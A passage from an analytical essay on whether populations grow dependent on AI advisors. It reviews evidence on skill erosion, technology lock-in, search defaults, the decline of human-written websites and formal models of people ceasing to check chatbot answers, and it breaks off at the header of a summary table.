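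Chatbots may have the opposite effect on confidence. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, people with access to a chatbot became more confident even though it was wrong about half the time. That discourages checking more than self-doubt does, because a person who underrates their own judgement might still ask a doctor. None of these studies tracked both confidence and performance on skill tests while people took up a tool, so it is still unclear whether people can lose confidence without losing the skill.

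### Why fading is hard to prove

People choose how much to use a tool, and whatever influences that choice may also affect their skill. This selection problem can appear even inside a randomised experiment. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% of participants with AI who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who reported not using the AI solved 89%.

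The 24-point gap between people who asked the AI for answers and people who didn't use it is probably not all due to asking for answers. The control group, who had no AI, solved only 77% of the problems, 12 points less than the non-users. Ignoring an AI can hardly improve someone's score that much, so the non-users were probably more able or more motivated from the start, although a pretest of three easy problems had shown no significant difference between the groups. The fair comparison is between everyone who was offered AI and everyone who was not, which gives a gap of six points. Researchers can't make that comparison in most studies of ordinary AI or GPS use, because nobody assigned the tool at random.

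Testing the same people before and after they adopt a tool controls for stable differences between them, such as talent, but not for other things that changed in the meantime, such as the patients on a Polish waiting list or a trainee's growing experience. It also doesn't rule out that people who were already changing in some way used the tool more. For example, a driver who loses interest in exploring may both use GPS more and notice fewer landmarks three years later.

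A convincing study would randomly assign people to have the tool or go without it for several months. Researchers would test everyone's unaided skill at the start and end, and again after a period in which nobody had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without AI in random order. Until someone runs such a trial with chatbots, the claim that they erode existing skills will rest mostly on analogy.

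### From individual losses to a population's loss

Even if individual losses of skill are real, they add up to a loss across the population only if AI replaces practice that people would otherwise have had. Many people who ask a chatbot to explain a blood test could never have interpreted it themselves, so they have no skill at this to lose. But relying on the chatbot could still reduce their practice at comparing sources, which they need to check its answers. None of the studies above measured people's ability to notice a wrong answer about health or money.

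The losses also have to last, and people must not make up for them elsewhere. A student who learns little from homework may catch up in class. Liu and colleagues cite one trial, by Barcaui (2025), that found lasting harm to undergraduates' performance after AI-assisted coursework, but a single trial is weak evidence about the effect over a whole education.

Finally, the losses have to affect the same skills across most of the population, including specialists. If most people forget how to read a map but surveyors and mountain rescuers do not, everyone else can still ask them. The colonoscopy studies matter beyond medicine because a small decline among specialists could do more harm than a large one among people who would have consulted them anyway.

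A population can also lose a skill without any individual losing it, if the people who have it die and their successors never learn it. A simple formula gives the speed:

S(t) = s - (s - n) × t / L

S(t) is the share of adults who have the skill after t years, s is the share today, and n is the share among people who reach adulthood from now on. L is the length of adult life, about 60 years. The formula holds for the first L years and assumes that there are equal numbers of people at every adult age and that nobody gains or loses the skill during adulthood. If 80% of today's adults have a skill and only 40% of new adults do, the share falls to 73% after ten years, 60% after thirty and 40% after sixty. A researcher who followed today's adults throughout would find no decline, which would appear only when comparing people who were the same age in different years.

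The effects measured so far are smaller than in that example. Suppose every new generation were permanently 17% worse at some skill, the same gap as in the school trial. The average among all adults would fall by about 3% in ten years and 8.5% in thirty. The decline could be smaller because schools can adapt, or larger for skills that build on one another, since a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra.

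Professions turn over faster. If a career lasts 35 years and all training from now on involves AI, in about 17 years half the profession will have trained with it. The Polish doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience and trained before the software arrived, so we can infer little from their results about doctors who learn with AI from the start. The limited evidence on that group does not so far point to a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

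Topete and colleagues suggest that GPS may do more harm to people who adopt it before or while they learn to drive, though they did not test this. If the same is true of chatbots, the people to watch are those who grew up with them. Children who were 11 when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 will turn 18 in 2029. By 2040, people who had access to chatbots throughout secondary school will make up a little under a fifth of adults. Even if none of them learned a skill that all older adults had learned, about four-fifths of adults would still have it, unless older adults had lost it too.

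## How alternatives disappear and switching becomes costly

People who keep their own skills can still become dependent on AI advisors if other sources of advice disappear or become hard to use. Economists have studied this kind of lock-in since the 1980s, mainly with machines and technical standards, and still disagree about how often it does harm.

### Increasing returns

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because manufacturers improve them or users benefit from having the same one. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how this can trap people with the worse of two technologies. In his example, a new adopter's payoff depends on how many people have already chosen the same technology.

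| Previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

People arrive one at a time and choose whichever option is better for them at that moment. The first person chooses A because it gives them 10 units and B would give them 4. That makes A slightly better for the next person, so they choose it too, as does everyone after them. If payoffs rise evenly between the columns, 100 people who all choose A receive 1,495 units in total, compared with 1,885 if they had all chosen B. If more than 61 people adopt, the group as a whole would do better with B, but nobody has a reason to choose B first.

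The subsidy needed to persuade the next person to take B also grows as more people choose A. It is just over 7 units after ten people have chosen A, and just over 16 after 100.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) also analysed a case in which half the population prefers each technology and people arrive in random order. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example in which each person gets 2 extra units of value from their favourite, and every adopter adds 0.1 units to a technology's value. Once one technology leads by more than 20 adopters, even people who prefer the other one choose it. That takes about 440 adopters on average, and either technology can win, so you couldn't predict the winner even if you knew everyone's preferences.

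### The typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which David (1985) describes in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 so that its type bars would jam less often. Later machines did not need that layout, and some had one that David considers more sensible. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. But touch typing, which appeared late in that decade, was from the start a method for QWERTY keyboards. As more typists learned QWERTY, offices had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more typists a reason to learn it. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

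David also repeated a claim that retraining typists on the keyboard layout August Dvorak patented in 1932 would pay for itself within ten days. That figure came from US Navy experiments, and Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, point out that Dvorak himself supervised them. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, also concludes that QWERTY and its foreign variants suited their users well.

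### How often lock-in does harm

Liebowitz and Margolis object more generally that Arthur's example leaves out people who could profit from preventing the trap. Suppose a company owns technology B. If nobody has yet chosen A, the company has to cover the gap between A's 10 units and B's lower payoff for only the first 20 customers, which costs 63 units. After that, B is the better choice without a subsidy. With 100 customers, B creates 390 more units of value than A, so the company can easily recover its outlay. Customers who expect B to become popular might not need the subsidy at all.

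In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that past choices often have lasting effects, but that these effects usually do not show that a market has failed. The choice may have been as good as any other, or people could not have known that an alternative would turn out better. They count an error as a market failure only if people could have recognised and avoided it, or if it would still be worth correcting, and they know of few if any proven cases. Their best counterexample is the video recorder, where Sony's Beta format had a two-year head start but buyers moved quickly to VHS, which could record for longer.

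Puffert replies that adopters and suppliers often cannot foresee the payoffs, so nobody knows which technology to subsidise. He also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about typing instruction. QWERTY could have won through an accident of timing even if it is about as good as its rivals.

Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument in saying that markets don't often get stuck with bad products, but reliance can become entrenched even when the product is good. A keyboard layout can be as good as any other and still be nearly impossible to replace, and a population could make sensible choices about AI advice at every step and end up unable to do without it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) makes a similar theoretical argument, that individually reasonable delegation to AI lowers standards of knowledge for everyone.

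### Leaving a company or leaving AI

A person can be locked in to one company's chatbot or to AI advice in general. Competition helps with the first problem. If ChatGPT became worse or more expensive, Google and Anthropic would have a strong incentive to make switching easy, just as the owner of technology B did. This partly protects users from a single company's failures, though chatbots from different companies may make the same mistakes.

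Competition among AI companies does little to help someone stop relying on AI. These companies gain nothing by sending people back to a library, a volunteer forum or their own judgement, and often nobody owns these alternatives or can make money by promoting them. Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident that harmful lock-in gets corrected outside markets than within them, because outside markets no entrepreneur can profit by offering something better. Doctors and newspapers sell human alternatives, so the market may protect those better than it protects free forums.

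### Defaults

Search engines show that one company can gain most of the users while its competitors remain free and easily available. Pew Research Center found that the share of American search users who used Google more than any other engine rose from 47% in 2004 to 83% in 2012, while Yahoo's share fell from 26% to 6%. These figures cannot show whether people preferred Google or had just stopped considering other engines.

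*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom searched mostly on Google. The researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in that group switched to Microsoft's Bing. This suggests that nearly all of them were using Google because they wanted to.

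Trying Bing changed many people's minds, however. Allcott and colleagues offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of Google users accepted an offer of $10. When the researchers later asked them to choose again without payment, 33% of those who had switched stayed with Bing. Most of them said it was better than they had expected, so their earlier preference for Google had rested partly on not knowing Bing.

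A third group received $10 to change their default to Bing for only two days, with no instructions about what to do afterward. Of the 81% who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who remained said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to. So people can stay with a default they want to leave, even when leaving takes only a few clicks. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users are persistently inattentive in this way. They also estimate that without inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality, Bing's market share would rise from 11% to 24%, though most people would still use Google.

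One part of the experiment bears directly on whether people would leave an advisor that got worse. For some of the Google users offered $10 to try Bing, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. These users rated Bing's quality lower, but its share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The true effect could have been as large as nine points, and the payment may have kept some people there. Still, the result suggests that people can notice a decline in quality without leaving because of it.

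The experiment also gives reason to doubt that data alone keeps the leading company ahead. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to only 24.8%. We can't tell from this estimate whether chatbots gain more from their users' data.

This evidence all concerns lock-in to a company, since someone who moves from Google to Bing is still using a search engine. The sample was also better educated and richer than the country, and the two products are close substitutes. But the finding about experience may well extend to AI advice. People who have always asked a chatbot about their health have little basis for judging what a pharmacist or a nurse on the phone could offer, and asking them which they prefer would probably change their behavior as little as it changed that of Google users.

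### Answers that appear without being asked for

Search engines now show AI answers to people who have not chosen an AI advisor. Eddy reports that 59% of American adults saw AI summaries in search results often or extremely often in August 2026, up from 45% in 2025. The share who saw them extremely often rose from 23% to 32%. Some of this increase may come from people noticing the summaries more. In a separate Pew survey reported by Southern, 60% of adults said they read the summaries.

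Google and Bing both show AI summaries, so people can't avoid the summaries by switching from one to the other. They could stop using search engines altogether, but only 4% of adults say they don't use one.

Ordinary links remain available on search pages with AI summaries, but people seldom click them. In the Pew browsing data reported by Lieb, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Part of the gap between 8% and 15% would probably exist even without the summaries, because the searches that produce them may be simpler.

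Even a modest effect on each search could matter to websites that depend on these clicks. About 18% of the searches in Pew's data produced a summary. If the summaries caused the whole gap, they reduced total clicks on ordinary results by about 8%. At the same rates, summaries on half of all searches would reduce them by 23%. Both figures are upper estimates, because the summaries may explain only part of the gap.

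### Websites that lose their readers and writers

Arthur's model fits human-written websites better than it fits chatbots, but in reverse, because these sites get worse as they lose users. A forum is useful because many people answer questions there, so each person who leaves makes it slightly less useful to those who stay. A news site that loses readers also loses advertising and subscription revenue, and can then afford fewer reporters.

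The strongest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. In a 2024 paper in *PNAS Nexus*, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity there by about 25% within six months of its release. The site had already been declining for years, and many users complained of strict moderation. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, the researchers compared the site with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful.

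The researchers found no significant change in the ratings that posts received, and experienced users cut back about as much as beginners. This suggests that the site lost useful questions to ChatGPT as well as simple or repetitive ones. A programmer with a ten-year-old problem can still find a human answer online, but there may be none for a fault in software released this year.

Wikipedia has held up better. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that page views by people had fallen about 8% in a year, and blamed AI answers and social media. The trend is less certain because the foundation had only just corrected its counts for bots that looked like human readers. An earlier study by Neal Reeves and colleagues found little evidence that ChatGPT had reduced the number of edits or editors, though fewer readers could eventually mean fewer new editors.

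News publishers report larger losses. Chartbeat, a company that measures their audiences, found that visits from Google search fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. That comparison starts in the month of an American presidential election, when interest in news was unusually high, and publishers were also losing audiences to online video. Google said in August 2025 that the total clicks it sent to websites were roughly stable. Both could be right if clicks moved from news sites to other websites. A fall in visits also does not show how many newsrooms have closed or shrunk, which is what would remove the alternative.

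Websites can also stay available and in use but lose some of the independence from AI that made them a valuable alternative. *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (Southern, 2026) describes a sample of web pages in which 10% showed signs of AI authorship, and 35% did among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Detection of AI writing is imperfect, and a person may have checked the facts on a page that an AI drafted. But a reader who leaves a chatbot for the open web now has a fair chance of reading another AI's work, especially on recent subjects.

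### When there is no doctor to ask

Some people lacked a human alternative before they turned to AI. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 19% of people who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a professional as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment. About a third of adults had used AI this way, so between 6% and 12% of all adults had at least one of these reasons, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

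Lower-income and younger users cited cost and access more often. Of users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost and 25% cited access. Of users under 30, 29% cited cost and 38% cited access, which may help explain why they follow up with a provider less often than older users.

In a Gallup survey reported by HealthDay (2026), 14% of people who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days said they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit, and 27% said they did not want to pay for one. Most of the 27% could presumably have seen a doctor but did not think the visit was worth the price, and AI may have influenced that judgment by offering something useful for little or no money. Another 18% said they were too embarrassed to talk to a person, a problem that cheaper appointments would not solve.

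More than half of the AI users in the survey said they used AI to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor. Shortages and high prices therefore explain a minority of AI health use. Both also existed long before chatbots, so they are not evidence that AI is driving doctors out. Clinics seem unlikely to close soon for lack of patients when so many people can't get an appointment. Telephone advice lines and similar services for minor complaints are more at risk, because a chatbot can replace most of what they do.

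### A chatbot that knows its user

Typists were reluctant to give up QWERTY because they had spent months learning it. Users of AI advisors make a similar investment without noticing, because a chatbot that stores past conversations builds a record of their illnesses, work and family that a competitor lacks. The record may also make the chatbot's advice slightly more persuasive, as personal details did in the British trial.

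Leaving a chatbot is easier when more of the user's record can be moved to another. ChatGPT and some of its competitors let users download their conversations, and users can also ask one chatbot to write out what it has stored, then paste that into another. European data protection law gives people a right to transfer data they have provided to a company, but not what the company has inferred from it. Users can therefore move the facts they have provided more easily than the adjustments a chatbot has made in response to them. It is not known how many people stay with a chatbot for this reason. Switching costs were negligible in the search experiment, but people lose much less when they leave a search engine than when they leave a chatbot.

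Stored memory locks people in to a company rather than to AI in general, because a rival chatbot is always available. Making that memory easier to transfer would weaken this lock-in but could strengthen reliance on AI. If people can carry ten years of conversations from one chatbot to the next, every chatbot they try will be able to use that history, while a new doctor or financial adviser will still have to start from the beginning.

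## Models of when a whole population stops checking

A chatbot's memory ties people to it individually, but whether they check its answers may depend on what other people do. Someone whose colleagues all paste in AI answers without reading them may feel that spending ten minutes checking a source is a waste. Surveys and single-session experiments can't show where this mutual influence leads, so several researchers have modeled it mathematically. The four most relevant models, from 2025 and 2026, differ in what the population gets stuck with.

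### Solving, accepting or checking

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who each face 100 tasks. A person can solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer, or use the answer but verify it. A correct result is worth 1, a partly correct one ½ and a wrong one 0. Solving and verifying both take effort, and harder tasks take more.

People in the model decide whether to check the AI's answers based on a tally of how often its past answers were correct, partly correct or wrong. Verifying an answer adds the true result to the tally. Accepting an answer unchecked adds an entry that counts for less and is biased in the AI's favour, because an unnoticed error can be recorded as a success. People who stop checking therefore stop finding out whether the AI is reliable enough to go unchecked.

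Compared with accepting an answer, verifying it brings this gain:

gain = ½ × m × P(partly correct) + e × p × P(wrong) - cost of checking

Suppose someone believes the AI is partly correct 10% of the time and wrong another 10%. If they check, they have a 0.5 chance (m) of turning a partly correct answer into a correct one, a 0.7 chance (e) of spotting a wrong answer, and a 0.5 chance (p) of then solving the task themselves. Checking gains them 0.025 + 0.035 = 0.06 of a correct answer. With Biswas's default settings, checking carries a penalty of 0.10 on a task of medium difficulty, so it isn't worthwhile.

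People in the simulation don't always take the best option. A parameter θ, their decisiveness, sets how strongly they favour it. With θ = 10, if one option is worth 0.1 more than the other, they choose it about 2.7 times as often.

The last part of the model is social proof, which makes accepting an answer unchecked more attractive by s times the share of a person's contacts who did so on the previous task. If s is 0.6 and none of the contacts checked, the effect is the same as raising the AI's expected score by 60 percentage points. That is a strong effect, and Biswas chose the range of s without estimating it from data.

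It is plausible that people have some influence on whether others check AI advice. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) describe how one relative's AI-backed certainty about politics could lower a whole household's standards of evidence, even among members who never use AI. But they also point out that conversations with chatbots are private. People may know that their friends use AI without knowing whether they check it, so social proof in real life may rest largely on guesses.

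### When two stable states exist

To see when social proof could tip a population, Biswas reduces the choice to two options, accepting the AI's answer unchecked or being careful. The population is in equilibrium when

u = σ(θ(su - c))

Here u is the share of people who accept answers unchecked, and c is the advantage of being careful, leaving aside social influence. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)), turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The equation is mean-field, meaning that everyone responds to the population average and not to particular contacts. Its right-hand side is the share who would accept answers unchecked if they saw a share u doing so. A solution is a value of u at which these two shares are equal.

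If u rises by one percentage point, the right-hand side rises by θs × u(1 - u) points. This increase is largest, at θs/4 points, when half the population accepts answers unchecked. When θs is below 4, each extra point of unchecked use brings less than one further point, and the population ends up at the same level wherever it started. When θs is above 4, an extra point can bring more than one further point in the middle of the range, and the population may settle at either a low level or a high one.

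Strong imitation isn't enough, however. Both states exist only if c lies between two limits, which come from the "fold points" of the curve:

u± = ½(1 ± √(1 - 4/(θs)))

c± = su± - (1/θ) ln(u± / (1 - u±))

With θ = 10 and s = 0.6, θs is 6 and the fold points are u = 0.21 and u = 0.79. Putting the fold points into the second formula gives limits for c of about 0.26 and 0.34. Solving the equation for several values of c shows what happens between these limits.

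| Advantage of being careful, c | Unchecked use if most people used to check | Unchecked use if most people used not to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.34 | 4% | 82% |
| 0.30 | 7% | 93% |
| 0.26 | 18% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 96% |

A tipping point is a parameter value at which a population's stable state disappears, so that a tiny further change moves the population to a distant stable state. Hysteresis means that the tipping points for leaving a state and returning to it differ. Here, a population of checkers tips into unchecked use when c falls below 0.26 and returns to checking only when c rises above 0.34.

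An improving AI could push a population past the lower tipping point, because fewer errors leave less for a careful person to catch. If the AI later got worse and c returned to 0.30, 93% of people would still accept its answers unchecked, compared with 7% if the population had never stopped checking. That would meet two parts of the test for entrenchment, since people would stay with the advisor when it got worse and would not go back to checking when the old conditions returned.

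But a c of 0.30 is high. If c is the gain from checking in the full model, it can't exceed the gap between the AI's average score and a perfect 1, so the AI would have to average 0.70 or less. In practice it would have to score even lower, because users miss some errors and can't correct others. For example, an AI that is wrong on 60% of tasks, with users who spot 90% of its errors and can solve 60% of the tasks themselves, gives a gain of 0.32 before subtracting the effort of checking. At θ = 10, no amount of social proof produces two stable states unless c is above 0.2. Everyday questions to a good chatbot fall below that threshold, so the equation has only one equilibrium for them. Hysteresis is more of a concern for questions where a missed error would do far more harm than an ordinary wrong answer, a difference the model's scoring ignores.

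### A slide instead of a jump

The jump disappears in the full simulation. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the share of tasks on which people verified the answer fell smoothly from 0.29 to 0.002 as s rose from 0 to 0.6. Overreliance, which counts unchecked answers weighted by how wrong they were, rose smoothly from 0.30 to 0.52. There was also no hysteresis, because populations that began with low trust in the AI ended up in the same state as those that began with high trust at every value of s, even when Biswas raised θ to 30.

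Biswas's explanation is that simulated people differ from one another and act partly at random, and that the advantage of being careful keeps changing with their trust, skill and tasks. Differences between people multiply the effect of imitation by a factor ρ, which is less than 1, so two stable states require θs to exceed 4/ρ instead of 4. When θs is 6, there are no longer two stable states once ρ drops below two-thirds.

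The test offers limited reassurance because most of these people seem not to have been checking answers to begin with. Overreliance was 0.52 when almost nobody verified, so the starting value of 0.30 suggests that nearly 60% already accepted answers unchecked without any social proof. In the simple equation, such a majority makes c negative, and a negative c never gives two stable states. The simulation therefore shows that a population with little reason to check stops checking gradually. It is weaker evidence about a population in which most people check for good reasons.

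Contact between people did not by itself reduce checking. When people learned from each other's experiences with the AI, their opinions converged, but average overreliance stayed at 0.30 to 0.31. This was true whether links were spread evenly or concentrated on a few popular people. Who was popular mattered only when people passed on opinions instead of experiences. In that case, making the best-connected people sceptical initially lowered overreliance from 0.299 to 0.272.

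Biswas expects real populations to lose the habit of checking gradually, which would be less dramatic than a collapse but harder to notice.

### Making checking visible

Biswas also tried three remedies on a population in which s was 0.3 and few people still verified. "Loss" in the table is how much worse people's choices were, on average, than the best available ones.

| Change to the simulation | Tasks verified | Overreliance | Loss |
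|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| People see others verifying and find it more attractive | 100% | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Social proof for unchecked use weakened by 40% | 17% | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Verifying made 75% cheaper | 12% | – | 0.24 |

Making verification visible starts the same social feedback in the opposite direction. Each person who checks encourages others to check, and above a certain strength of encouragement, the whole population starts checking. Making verification easier doesn't remove the influence of people who use AI advice without checking it.

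The ranking depends heavily on how strongly each remedy was applied. Visible checking could add as much as 1.0 to the appeal of verifying, whereas making checking easier reduced the effort by only about 0.11 on an average hard task. Biswas reports that weaker versions of the visibility remedy brought only partial recovery. The other two remedies are easier to compare fairly, because weakening social proof by 40% removes at most 0.12 from the appeal of unchecked use. At these nearly equal strengths, weakening social proof still did better than making checking easier, by 17% to 12%. However, Biswas's own sensitivity analysis found that the effort of verification affected overreliance in this setting more than any other parameter tested, so it would be premature to give up on making sources easier to check.

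### Beliefs that return as evidence

Qiu and colleagues model a population that gets stuck with a false belief. In their main example, one AI and N - 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every person takes their own noisy measurement and hears the AI's estimate, and the AI learns from everyone's current beliefs. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by λ1, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ2. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

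Nobody allows for the fact that the AI's estimate already contains their own belief. When it comes back to them, they count it as fresh evidence and become more confident, and the AI then learns from that confidence. The critical threshold is

(N - 1)λ1λ2 = 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which borrowed confidence grows on each round trip between people and the AI. If it is at or below 1, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while real measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so they never correct the errors of the first few rounds.

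Suppose there are 100 people and one AI (N = 101). If each side discounts the other to a tenth, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. If the product were 1.1, fifty trips around the loop would multiply the borrowed confidence by about 117. In simulations, estimates converged on the truth when the product was 0.9, and every run settled on a wrong value when it was 1.1. The result holds even if people trust the AI to different degrees, and it still holds if trust changes slowly, as long as the loop stays strong enough.

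Qiu and colleagues caution that even a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users may not pass this threshold, because people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group. It also matters whether the AI adds up its users' confidence or averages it. If all users together had a weight of 1, λ1 would be 1/(N - 1), the size of the population would cancel out, and the condition would become λ2 > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI's belief more than their own. Many participants in the puzzle experiments acted as if they did, but it is unknown how much weight AI companies' training gives to users' opinions.

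"False" in this theorem means only that the final belief is not exactly right. A hundred people's first measurements may average out close to the truth, and a population stuck at that average would be overconfident but nearly correct. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users.

Qiu and colleagues ran a second simulation in natural language, in which 100 copies of a small language model played the public and another played the authority they consulted. On four controversial topics, opinions converged near one extreme or the other. The instructions probably contributed, since they told the simulated public that the authority had expertise and required each member to take an unambiguous stance.

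For evidence from real users, they analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a website. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the feedback loop exists, variety should fall over time, and fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data arrives. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test.

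When Qiu and colleagues followed individual heavy users instead, the estimated effect of version changes was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two, which did not include their main measure (p = 0.07). New versions also differ from old ones in ways other than their training data, and people may bring different tasks to a more capable model. The researchers call the evidence early-stage. Even if the loss of variety were firmly established, it would not show that users' beliefs had become false or hard to change.

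A related model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu 2026) supports the concern about a single dominant advisor. In the model, an AI trains on a population's beliefs and feeds a summary back to it. If the AI updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves learning across different environments. Separate AIs trained on local or specialised data always improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one question.

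### When careful people fall behind

People may also stop checking because checking puts them at a disadvantage. Hila describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither did. Suppose two analysts each decide whether to check AI output before passing it on. If both check, each gets R. If both delegate without checking, each gets P. If only one delegates, that analyst gets T and the other gets S. Hila assumes that T > R > P > S.

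In an illustrative example, an analyst whose colleague checks gets a payoff of 4 by delegating and 3 by checking. If the colleague delegates, the analyst gets 2 by delegating and 1 by checking. Both therefore delegate and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both checked. Hila describes a "delegation lock-in" in which even people who would prefer to check stop doing so, because everyone around them produces more.

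Hila adapts Arthur's idea of increasing returns to explain why this can continue as quality declines:

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

U is what a person gains from delegating when n people do so, P is the quality of the results (not the payoff P above), C is the effort required, and r is the benefit of working the same way as one more person. If another thousand users lower P/C by 2 units but add 3 units of compatibility benefit, delegating becomes more attractive by one unit even though its results get worse.

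The prisoner's dilemma requires other people to bear much of the harm from an unchecked error. That is often true of errors in a report, a news article or computer code, but a patient who accepts a wrong answer about chest pain bears most of the harm and so has a selfish reason to check. People are more likely to stop checking answers to private health and money questions because they underestimate the risk than because they can pass it on.

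Hila treats lock-in as avoidable. A stubborn minority who value understanding or reliability could keep checking, or institutions could require sources and audits and penalise people who omit them. In small groups, Hila models openness about AI use and sources as a coordination game, in which people do best by matching their colleagues. High and low standards can then both be stable, much as in Biswas's equation, and a group may be able to move between them by discussing its rules. In a prisoner's dilemma, discussion is not enough unless it creates an obligation that people honour.

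### When shared knowledge runs down

An AI can be trustworthy in every case and still leave a population worse off. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case mainly wants to help that patient, but also learns a little that is useful to every doctor. An AI that gives good advice on the particular case removes the main reason for this effort, so the general knowledge that the effort would have produced is lost too.

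General knowledge needs constant renewal because the world changes:

X(next) = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + E))

X is the precision of general knowledge, Σ² is how fast the world changes, and E is the knowledge that people's combined efforts add. Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and X is 5. X stays at 5 if E is 5. If AI advice leads people to make less effort and E drops to 2, X falls to 4.1 in the next period. If E stayed at 2, X would level off at about 3.6.

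Whether it levels off depends on how people react to the loss. With less general knowledge, studying a particular case becomes less rewarding, so people put in still less effort. The key parameter is the elasticity of effort, ε, roughly the percentage by which people reduce their effort when its reward falls by 1%. When very little knowledge is left, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If ε is 2, people only halve their effort, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. If ε is 6, they cut it to an eighth, and knowledge drains away. The dividing line is ε = 4. (That the number 4 also appears in Biswas's condition is a coincidence.)

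Above that line, a society can have two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. As the AI becomes more accurate, the society needs a larger stock of knowledge to avoid collapsing into the second state. Past a critical accuracy, the first state disappears and the society eventually loses all its general knowledge. Below the line, this collapse does not occur, although a more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge.

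In the model, the remedy is for a regulator to switch off personalised AI advice until knowledge recovers, then permanently limit its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this politically infeasible and prefer better pooling of human knowledge, which always helps in the model.

The collapse also depends on the assumption that AI produces no general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, knowledge falls to a low level but not to zero. They note that AI already makes discoveries in fields where a computer can check the result, such as mathematical proof. The model is therefore more worrying for subjects such as medicine and politics, where checking is slow.

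Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and never overlaps with the next. Real societies include older people who pass on what they know, and people who enjoy learning regardless of the reward. Robbins argues that including them would change the main stability results. Nobody appears to have worked this out in the model, but the objection is credible because differences between people helped remove the jump in Biswas's simulation.

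Kallel and El Louadi's most serious criticism is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. They cite the 25% fall in activity on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, but say that programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats or turned to harder problems that also produce public knowledge.

As a rough calculation, if effort fell by 25% and ε were exactly 4, the reward for effort would have fallen by about 7%. ChatGPT probably reduced the reward for working through a programming question by much more than that, which would put ε below 4 and rule out the trap. But the longer-term response could be stronger. If activity eventually fell by 75%, ε would be below 4 only if the reward had fallen by more than 29%, and it would be much harder to tell whether it had. Posts on one website are also a crude measure of how hard people think.

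### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

| Model | What gets locked in | Assumption that drives the result | Condition | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
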